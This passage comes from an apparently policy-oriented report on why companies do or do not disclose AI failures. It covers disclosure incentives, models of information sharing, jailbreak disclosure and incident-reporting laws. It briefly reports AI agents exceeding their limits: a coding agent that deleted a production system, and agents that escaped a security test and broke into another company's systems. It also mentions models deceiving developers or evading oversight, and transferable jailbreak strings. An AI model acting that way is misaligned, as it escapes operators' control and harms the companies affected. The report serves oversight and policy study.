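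Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, which found that share prices reacted less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the relevant AI risk. One interpretation is that investors had already allowed for the risk. Another is that the companies with the most thorough warnings were large, and large companies' shares fall less after AI failures anyway.

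Event studies suggest that investors punish some failures, which supports part of the reputation argument. But a company deciding whether to disclose a failure needs to compare the loss from disclosing it with the loss if someone else exposes it later, multiplied by the chance that anyone will. Suppose the retailer's value would fall by $1 million if it announced the short refunds and by $3 million if a newspaper exposed them. Silence would then cost less on average if the chance of exposure were below one in three. None of these studies measures the difference between the loss from disclosure and the loss from exposure.

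### Fear of backlash

HiddenLayer's survey of IT and security leaders provides the most direct evidence on motive. In it, 53% admitted withholding reports of breaches because they feared a backlash, while 85% supported mandatory disclosure.

The two positions are compatible, although HiddenLayer calls this "a widening hypocrisy". A company that is alone in reporting a breach may look unusually careless to customers. If every company has to report, customers can see that breaches are common, and each report does less damage. In terms of Dye's model, a legal duty to look for breaches and report them would also stop companies that hide breaches from passing as companies that don't know of any. If both percentages refer to all the respondents, at least 38% withheld a report and also supported a rule against doing so.

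There are reasons not to take the 53% too literally. HiddenLayer has an interest in portraying AI breaches as common and badly handled, and stricter reporting rules could bring it customers. Its public summary doesn't specify whom the respondents failed to tell or how often. "Backlash" could mean angry customers, lawsuits, action by regulators or criticism from a manager. The question was about security breaches, so the answers may not apply to other failures, such as an assistant quoting the wrong return period.

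Within those limits, the survey supports the claim that some people who knew about a failure kept it quiet because they feared the reaction, which the filing studies can't show. It doesn't establish how much of the silence about AI failures this fear explains.

### A disputed outage at Amazon

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at AWS, its cloud-computing business. The main one, in December 2025, lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon also sells. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that the agent had deleted and recreated a system that customers used. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

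Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and saying that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The disruption had affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the press it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

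The two sides also disagree about the second incident. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The company had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something went wrong elsewhere at Amazon.

The accounts of the December outage differ less than the headlines suggest. Both involve an engineer using an AI tool, and neither side disputes that the outage was limited. They disagree mainly about which cause to blame. An engineer at another company would want to know both why the tool had so much access and why it then took such drastic action. In its reply, Amazon explains the access in general terms and doesn't address why the tool acted as it did.

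Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This could well be right, but Amazon gave no error rates in its reply. According to TechRadar, the company never released its internal report on the cause.

Amazon had reasons to understate the incident because it sells both the cloud service and the coding agent, and the unnamed sources may have had reasons to exaggerate it. Outsiders can't tell whose account is more accurate without the internal report. They probably wouldn't have heard Amazon's account at all if the newspaper hadn't published first.

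### When explaining a failure pays

AI companies sometimes publish detailed accounts of their own failures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It explained that the update had done well in its standard tests, but that some expert testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem on three faults that had made its Claude models give worse answers for several weeks. It acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting.

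In both cases the public already knew that something was wrong. Users had posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. Claude's users had complained for weeks, and some suspected that Anthropic was secretly reducing quality to save money. Anthropic denied this and described the faults, which were embarrassing but less damaging to the company than the rumour.

This fits Grossman and Milgrom's argument that a company speaks when the truth looks better than what people assume from its silence. Once users have seen the failure themselves, they know the company has something to explain, so it can no longer pass for one that might not have noticed anything. Amazon's statement fits too. Amazon disclosed a misconfigured role in one region, which sounded better than an AI agent taking down the cloud, and kept the internal report private.

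The accounts were also useful to paying customers. Software developers who build products on Claude need to know whether a bad answer came from their own code or from Anthropic's servers, and whether the fault has been fixed. Announcing a repair along with the failure gives them a reason to stay. The furniture retailer's customers would have much less use for an explanation of how the order system handles gift cards.

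Companies may get less credit for reporting a failure late, as Anthropic found when it told the Philadelphia police about the false tip. They may conclude from this that they should report sooner, or not at all.

These are a few prominent cases involving companies that both provide and deploy AI. They don't show that candour increased anyone's revenue, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI or Anthropic had stayed silent. They also leave out companies that expected an explanation to go badly and never gave one.

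Deployers rarely have the same incentive. Nobody outside the retailer has noticed a pattern in the short refunds, so there is no damaging rumour to correct. When it repays the 400 customers, it usually only needs to tell them "we found an error in your refund". If it announced that an AI assistant had been involved, it would draw attention to a problem that its competitors may also have but have not mentioned.

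The retailer could warn other shops anonymously. It would then avoid most of the damage to its reputation and lose few customers, but the warning wouldn't attract new ones.

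## Competition, confidentiality and the free-rider problem

Even an anonymous warning about the short refunds would take an engineer's time, and most of the benefit would go to other shops. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Street lighting is a standard example. A published failure report is close to a public good because every shop can learn from it, including shops that never publish their own.

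### The arithmetic of one report

Suppose that investigating a fault and writing it up costs one firm c, and that the report is worth b to each of n firms, including the one that writes it. The firms gain as a group if nb > c, but the firm that writes the report gains only if b > c. With 20 firms, a cost of $6,000 and a value of $1,000 per firm, the report would create $20,000 of value, but the firm that wrote it would lose $5,000, so no firm has a reason to write it.

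If the report is worth $8,000 to each shop, the retailer will investigate for its own benefit. But it gets its $8,000 even if it keeps the report private, and sharing may help rivals catch up. Suppose the resulting loss, d, is $3,000 in sales.

| Net result | Report worth $1,000 per shop | Report worth $8,000 per shop |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 shops together, if the author shares (before any loss d) | +$14,000 | +$154,000 |
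| Author, if it keeps the report private | −$5,000 | +$2,000 |
| Author, if it shares and rivals don't catch up | −$5,000 | +$2,000 |
| Author, if it shares and loses $3,000 to rivals | −$8,000 | −$1,000 |

If b is high enough, the author will write the report, but whenever d is above zero, the author does better by not sharing it.

How much business a company loses by sharing a lesson with rivals depends on the lesson. A retailer would lose almost no sales if it helped other shops stop underpaying gift-card refunds. It could lose many if it spent a year learning which questions its AI assistant can answer without human checks, and then told its rivals.

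There is little direct evidence of how often companies reason this way. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), Agarwal and Nene write that telecom operators are often reluctant to disclose AI incidents because of commercial sensitivity and reputational risk, but they didn't measure either motive. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security. The public-good argument predicts that companies will value sharing but do little of it, though fear of lawsuits would produce the same pattern.

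### A model in which nobody shares

Two economic models of cybersecurity reach different conclusions about whether companies will share. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn consider two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Each firm tries to minimise

P(x, θy) × L + x

x is the firm's own spending, y is the other firm's spending, θ is the share of its security knowledge that the other firm passes on, L is the loss from a breach, and P is the chance of one. By assumption, a breach at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits, so there is no loss d.

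In the simplest version of the free-rider problem, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two firms each want $100,000 worth of protection, and a firm that shares passes on half of what it learns.

| Arrangement | Shop A spends | Shop B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both share | $66,667 | $66,667 |
| Only B shares | $50,000 | $100,000 |

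Both shops are equally well protected in every row. If someone could enforce sharing, each would save a third of its budget. But A can save even more by keeping quiet, because B then has to spend more on its own security, and A learns from that spending too. B now pays $100,000 whether it shares or not, so even a tiny cost of sharing would make it stop.

Gordon and colleagues conclude that enforced sharing lowers both firms' total costs, but that firms share nothing when the choice is theirs. Sharing can lower costs and still weaken security, because firms may cut their own security spending too far. In one of the paper's examples, sharing raises the chance of a breach from 0.185% to 0.194%, even though the firm is better off overall.

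One proposed remedy is for a sharing group to charge each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then care about a breach at another member as much as one of its own. Someone would have to verify those losses, which would be difficult for AI failures that the deployer hasn't noticed.

The little evidence available in 2003 fitted the model. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified their industry's information-sharing centre. But embarrassment or legal advice could also explain those answers.

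### A model in which rivals gain

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) presents a model that includes customers and prices. In the model, two firms that sell similar products first decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Customers have more confidence in a firm if its rival shares security knowledge with it, but that information may leak and drive customers away from the firm that supplied it.

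In this model, both firms share some information but never all of it. When firm A shares more, customers trust firm B more, so B can raise its price, which reduces the pressure on A to cut its own. The effect is strongest when the products are close substitutes, so the firms that compete most closely have the most to gain from sharing. Larger firms also share more, because the benefit applies to more sales.

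The firms still share less than would be best for society, because neither counts the full benefit to its rival or to customers. If customers respond badly, so that a rival's sharing reduces demand for a firm's product instead of raising it, neither firm shares anything.

If shared knowledge also lowers a rival's cost of making each additional sale, the rival can cut its prices. Gal-Or and Ghose find that this weakens the incentive to share and can bring back free-riding.

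### Which model fits which deployer

Gal-Or and Ghose's argument works only if customers notice the sharing, or at least its results. Their example is companies that sell security software to big corporations, because those customers pay attention to such things. Robotaxi operators may be in a similar position. A crash involving one company's car can put passengers off all robotaxis, so an operator may gain by warning a rival about a dangerous situation that its own cars misread.

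Few people choose a furniture shop or a hospital because it exchanges failure reports. Gordon and colleagues' model is the better guide for AI tools that customers never see, such as a scan reader or a system that checks loan documents. If the deployers are hospitals in different cities, d may be close to zero, and paying someone to write the reports could be enough to solve the problem.

Many deployers pay for AI by usage, and the cost of human checking also rises with use. A lesson that lets a rival check fewer conversations therefore lowers the rival's cost per customer, and Gal-Or and Ghose expect less sharing in that case. Their model suggests that deployers will be more willing to share lessons about preventing alarming failures than lessons about running a service cheaply.

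Both models have only two firms, and neither includes lawsuits. They explain how incentives could work but aren't designed to predict how a particular bank or shop will behave.

### What contracts forbid

Even if a deployer is willing to help its rivals, its contract with its provider may prevent it from sharing what it has learned. Some software contracts forbid customers to publish test results. Oracle adopted such a term after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published unflattering results for its database in the 1980s, and people in the industry call it a "DeWitt clause". Microsoft's licence for its SQL Server database has required customers to get written approval before disclosing benchmark results. Amazon's cloud terms have been more permissive, allowing customers to publish tests if they include everything needed to repeat them and let Amazon test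 their products in return.

Confidentiality clauses in contracts for health-record software have also covered safety problems. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between US health systems and six big suppliers, including Epic. All but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and a 2020 rule made under it, barred suppliers of certified health software from restricting what users say about its security, its usability or their experience with it. Suppliers could still protect parts of the software that users don't see. A hospital could therefore tell others that its sepsis alerts came too late, but perhaps not reveal the formula behind them.

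The terms of an AI service can make even testing it risky. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms forbade users to bypass its safety measures, so a person who repeated a jailbreak to document it might have broken the terms, though OpenAI's publication policy welcomed research into weaknesses in its models. Business contracts often have a general confidentiality clause instead, and a cautious lawyer may read "confidential technical information" as including faults.

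These examples don't show how many AI deployers have signed such terms, and courts don't always enforce them. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews or test results. The furniture retailer probably accepted the standard contract, but a large buyer can negotiate for changes before it signs, such as the right to describe a fault to other customers once the provider has had time to repair it.

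### Customers' data and trade secrets

The retailer can explain the gift-card fault with an invented customer, an $80 lamp and a $12 gift card. Other failures are harder to describe without identifying the people they affected. If a bank finds that its credit model misjudges 40 applicants with an unusual combination of job and postcode, mentioning that combination may identify them. European data protection law and US medical privacy law don't restrict properly anonymised data, but chat logs are hard to anonymise because customers type many kinds of personal details into them.

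A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and publication ends the protection. A bank's thorough report on its fraud detector might include the score at which it blocks a payment and details of how the provider built the model. The bank can give away its own secret, but it needs the provider's permission to reveal the provider's.

### Competition law

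Lawyers may also worry about competition law, which forbids rivals to coordinate on matters such as prices. In April 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint policy statement on cyber threats. The FTC announced that properly designed sharing of threat information "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns". According to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, the agencies reasoned that such information is highly technical and very different from current or future prices and output. Braverman (2014) points out in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that the statement doesn't reduce a company's potential liability under privacy laws.

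The agencies were writing about cyberattacks, but the same reasoning should apply to most reports of AI faults. A warning about gift cards reveals nothing about prices, but a report on the discount jailbreak could reveal pricing information if it mentioned the retailer's usual discount limit. Two shops that responded by agreeing on a lower limit could be guilty of price-fixing, even if they only meant to prevent abuse.

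The US currently lacks more general guidance. In December 2024, the DOJ and FTC withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In February 2026, they asked for comments on possible new guidance. The FTC listed information and data sharing among the topics, but the agencies had not released a draft at that point.

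The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection in some cases. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that it protects companies that share cyber threat information from antitrust liability, lawsuits and public-records requests. This might help a bank that warns others about a jailbreak used by fraudsters. It wouldn't help with drift or short refunds, which involve no attack. The Act's definition of a threat also excludes behaviour that only breaks consumer terms of service, so it may not cover some jailbreaks.

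Companies can't count on the Act remaining in force. It lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 and again briefly in early 2026. As of November 2026, a stopgap extended its protections only until 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks and utilities want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

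A separate antitrust lawsuit may be making lawyers more nervous. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the companies of coordinating to slow AI development. Senators have tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

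Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one said that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several would welcome official guidance. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) favours a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate AI security work. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

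A retailer that sends other shops a fault report has much less to fear from competition law than one that agrees with them to delay a product, because the report doesn't deprive customers of something they could have bought. The law is a reason to leave prices out of the report, but a poor reason not to send it.

### The case for keeping a jailbreak secret

Attackers can read failure reports too. Copying a jailbreak takes a minute, while repairing the system may take weeks. Suppose 200 shops use the same assistant, each needs ten days to protect itself, and attackers who know the jailbreak's wording can take $500 a day from each shop until then. Publishing the wording before anyone else knows it could cost the shops up to $1 million.

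If the wording that exploits a fault is already popular on a bargain-hunters' forum, publishing it helps attackers much less, and silence mainly hurts the shops that haven't heard about it. The argument for secrecy is also weak for faults that nobody can exploit, such as refunds that come out $12 short.

Security researchers deal with this problem through staged disclosure. They privately tell whoever can fix the flaw, then publish the details once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, a software maker could ask for silence indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details so that users can install the update.

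Reports can leak while they are still meant to be private. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a hacker who intercepted documents from CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that handles reports of security flaws, and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

Staged disclosure is harder with language models because one flaw can affect many of them. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues used openly available models to create jailbreak strings. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though much less often on Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing. Each company could block the known strings, but anyone could use the method to create new ones.

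A provider usually can't fix such a weakness by correcting a line of code. It can retrain the model or add a filter, but a reworded attack may get past either one, and both may block legitimate requests. Nobody can update every downloaded copy of a model. A researcher may therefore have to warn dozens of companies, any of which might leak the details, without everyone ever agreeing that the flaw is fixed.

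Deployers can often describe a defence without describing the attack. For example, a shop could advise others to enforce the discount limit in the order software, where the assistant can't change it. This advice would help any shop, and attackers would learn very little from it.

### Two banks find the same fault

Suppose two banks, A and B, use the same provider's model to screen payments for fraud. Each discovers that certain words in a payment's reference field can make the model approve a suspicious transfer. Bank A has built a filter that removes the words, but Bank B has no defence yet. Neither knows that the other has found the fault.

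| Whom the bank tells | What Bank A gains or loses | What Bank B gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | A repair that may also stop wordings its filter misses | A repair that it can't make itself |
| The other bank | Confirmation that the fault is in the model, and perhaps new examples, but a better-defended rival | Possibly a copy of A's filter, which would help the same day |
| Everyone, immediately | More attackers trying to get round its filter | More attackers and no defence |
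| Everyone, after the repair | Some goodwill, at the cost of staff time and embarrassment | The same |

Both banks should tell the provider. Bank A could leave that to someone else, but if a repair is worth $200,000 to it and a report costs $5,000, waiting is the better choice only if the bank is more than 97.5% sure that someone else will report the fault. The incentive to free-ride is weak when a repair is worth 40 times the cost of reporting.

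Bank A has less reason to tell Bank B what it has learned. Fraudsters who can't get past A's filter may move to B, and A may be content with that. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left this possibility out of their model, but noted that a firm has an incentive not to share if it profits from a rival's breach. A would have more reason to help if criminals were moving money stolen from B through accounts at A.

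Bank B has much more to gain from making contact, but it doesn't know that Bank A has a filter. Making contact would also mean admitting to a competitor that it is undefended.

Publishing the details immediately would hurt both Bank A and Bank B. Publishing them after the repair would do little harm, but by then both banks would already have what they need. Banks that use another company's model with the same weakness would benefit most, but A and B would gain little by warning them.

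## Laws that compel companies to report

Bank A would have a stronger reason to report an AI failure if the law required it. Governments have begun to require such reports, but most of the new rules apply to a few large developers and leave out ordinary deployers. The table compares the main rules. A "frontier developer" is a company that trains the most powerful AI models.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | How fast, and to whom | Who else learns of it |
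|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 | Deployers and providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | The deployer tells the provider and the national authority immediately. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report to the authority. | The European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay", to the EU's AI Office | National authorities in some cases |
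| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, to state or emergency officials | The public, through anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours, to a new state office | The public, through the office's annual reports |
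| US Standing General Order on vehicle crashes, 2025 version | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | A crash that meets set criteria | Five days for serious crashes and monthly for others, to the road-safety regulator | The public, with redactions |

### What Europe asks of deployers

The AI Act is the only law in the table that will bind a wide range of deployers, such as employers, lenders and hospitals. Its duties cover "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and many medical devices. The furniture retailer's assistant isn't one of them. Payment screening at Banks A and B isn't either, because the Act's credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection.

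The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may put people at risk, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

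Suppose an employer finds in spring 2028 that its CV-screening tool has been rejecting women because of their sex, and tells the provider and the authority the same day. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the tool and the harm, and within 15 days. The limit is ten days if someone dies, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or harms people across several countries. A company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

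The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It can't alter the system in a way that might hide the cause without first telling the authority. If the employer can't reach the provider, the employer takes on the provider's duties. The Commission's draft guidance treats 24 hours without an answer as a failure to reach the provider, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

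The authority has seven days to act and must notify the Commission. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to warn other employers. Another article requires a provider to inform its deployers when it corrects a system that breaks the Act, so other users of the same tool may hear about the fault. Employers who use another provider's tools probably won't, even if those tools have the same fault.

The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Without the Act's monitoring requirement, this would reward companies for not looking for incidents. But the provider writes the instructions that define how much monitoring a deployer must do. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance, which may not require checking an AI model's answers.

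### How serious is serious?

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how companies should apply this definition.

The draft counts indirect harm, such as when an AI system misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, or when a credit model wrongly marks someone as unreliable and the lender refuses a loan. However, for AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of one, Article 73 requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries to patients fall under the separate reporting rules for medical devices.

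In other places the draft narrows the duty. The Act doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious, but the Commission would have companies report only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. A lender would probably not have to report wrongly refusing one borrower, but it would have to report a model that excluded whole neighbourhoods. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

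The Commission's reason for these limits is that authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. But the limits also remove early warnings. The first wrongly refused borrower may be the only sign of a fault that will later affect thousands, and near misses fall outside the definition. Companies and authorities in 27 countries also have to apply the same vague words, and in 2024 *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identified judging the threshold uniformly as a key difficulty.

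### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Deployers don't have to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 26 and most other rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter and took effect in August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did delay the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A provider can therefore argue that it has nothing to report before December 2027.

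Many older systems may never come under the reporting duty. If a high-risk system is already in use on the starting date, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private lender could keep running a 2026 credit model for years without having to report its failures under the Act.

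The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office passes the information to the authority in the company's home country.

The authorities need the extra time too. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance on incident reports by August 2025, but it published only a draft that September. The final version was still not out when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in summer 2026. By then only a handful of countries had told the Commission which authority would be their main contact for the Act.

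### Laws for frontier developers

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. An injured person may still be able to use the report in a private lawsuit.

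The United States has no comparable federal law. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that existing rules cover some consequences of AI failures. For example, all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and listed companies must tell investors about material cyberattacks. These rules apply to deployers too, but they wouldn't cover a wrong refund, a late sepsis alert or a biased hiring tool.

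State laws on AI incidents concentrate on frontier developers. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law counts an incident as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law will set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, at 72 hours, but use essentially the same definition.

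In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to a policy brief by the AI governance think tank GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI was therefore not legally required to tell California anything, but it published an account of the incident.

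The European threshold for reporting is also in dispute. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident, but the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the incident met the Act's definition, since it killed or injured nobody and did no serious harm to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that similar incidents may not have to be reported in future. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach.

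Another incident produced no formal report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of an incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and was in touch with OpenAI about it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, basic facts that a useful reporting system would already have supplied.

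A hospital, bank or shop that only uses a frontier model has no duty under any of these laws. If its assistant fails, the failure may go unreported because the developer never learns of it.

### Washington's voluntary practices

In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. Hoefer explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

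Unlike SB 53, the practices cover near misses. Under the practices, companies should also do much more than give notice. They should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. The agencies set up channels for companies to share incidents and near misses with them.

But they leave out most of what deployers see. An incident doesn't count as a control incident if an attacker was its main cause, so the furniture retailer's discount jailbreak wouldn't qualify. The short refunds, in which the assistant did as instructed but received the wrong number, wouldn't qualify either. Both also happened in ordinary use rather than in training or testing.

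The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. However, no federal statute imposes a general duty to report such incidents.

Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". At the end of November, no federal law clearly required such reports, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

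### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Robotaxis are one example of an AI system whose operators must file reports. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order requiring reports from more than 100 manufacturers and operators. It covered automated driving, in which the car drives itself, and driver assistance, in which a person must remain in charge.

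Companies had to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Some crashes, such as those that sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, required a first report within a day and an update within ten days. Operators of automated vehicles also had to send monthly reports on less serious crashes.

These triggers don't depend on who was at fault. An operator has to report a crash even if another driver ran a red light, whereas a provider under the AI Act first has to decide whether its system probably caused the harm. The order also defined notice broadly, so a company that learned of a crash from a news story or a customer's complaint had to report it even if its own monitoring had missed it.

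By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. It had many cars on the road, and they sent it crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers often depended on customers to report crashes, so the count doesn't show that Tesla's cars were the most dangerous. NHTSA warned against comparing companies because the figures did not account for how many vehicles each had or how far they drove.

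Dividing these counts by mileage gives crash rates. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo combined the company's crash reports with its record of 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023. They found about 0.4 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers. Waymo was studying its own cars, but a federal order had required it to file the underlying crash reports, with penalties for omitting any.

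The reports have also helped NHTSA find faults. In May 2024 it opened an investigation after learning of 22 incidents involving Waymo's cars, some of them through reports filed under the order. Several cars had hit gates or chains. A year later Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles.

NHTSA publishes the reports, so other companies can read them. However, a company can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. In 2025, the written accounts of Tesla's robotaxi crashes were blacked out in the public data, while Waymo's were readable. Other operators could see when and where a Tesla had crashed, but not what it had been doing.

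The order did not cover near misses. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in its way, for instance by blocking a fire engine. Operators did not have to report these cases to NHTSA unless there was a crash.

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025 to reduce the burden on companies. The deadline for reporting serious crashes went from one day to five. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the property damage was likely to exceed $1,000. These changes also reduced the evidence about mild failures, which are the most common kind.

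Late reports have been a problem too. In August 2025 NHTSA began auditing Tesla because some of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

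More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to a later inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. The staff at the meetings planned to play the video without explaining it. Poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

Cruise then filed its one-day report and ten-day update under the Standing General Order. Both described the collision but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video.

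| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and at least two years of closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

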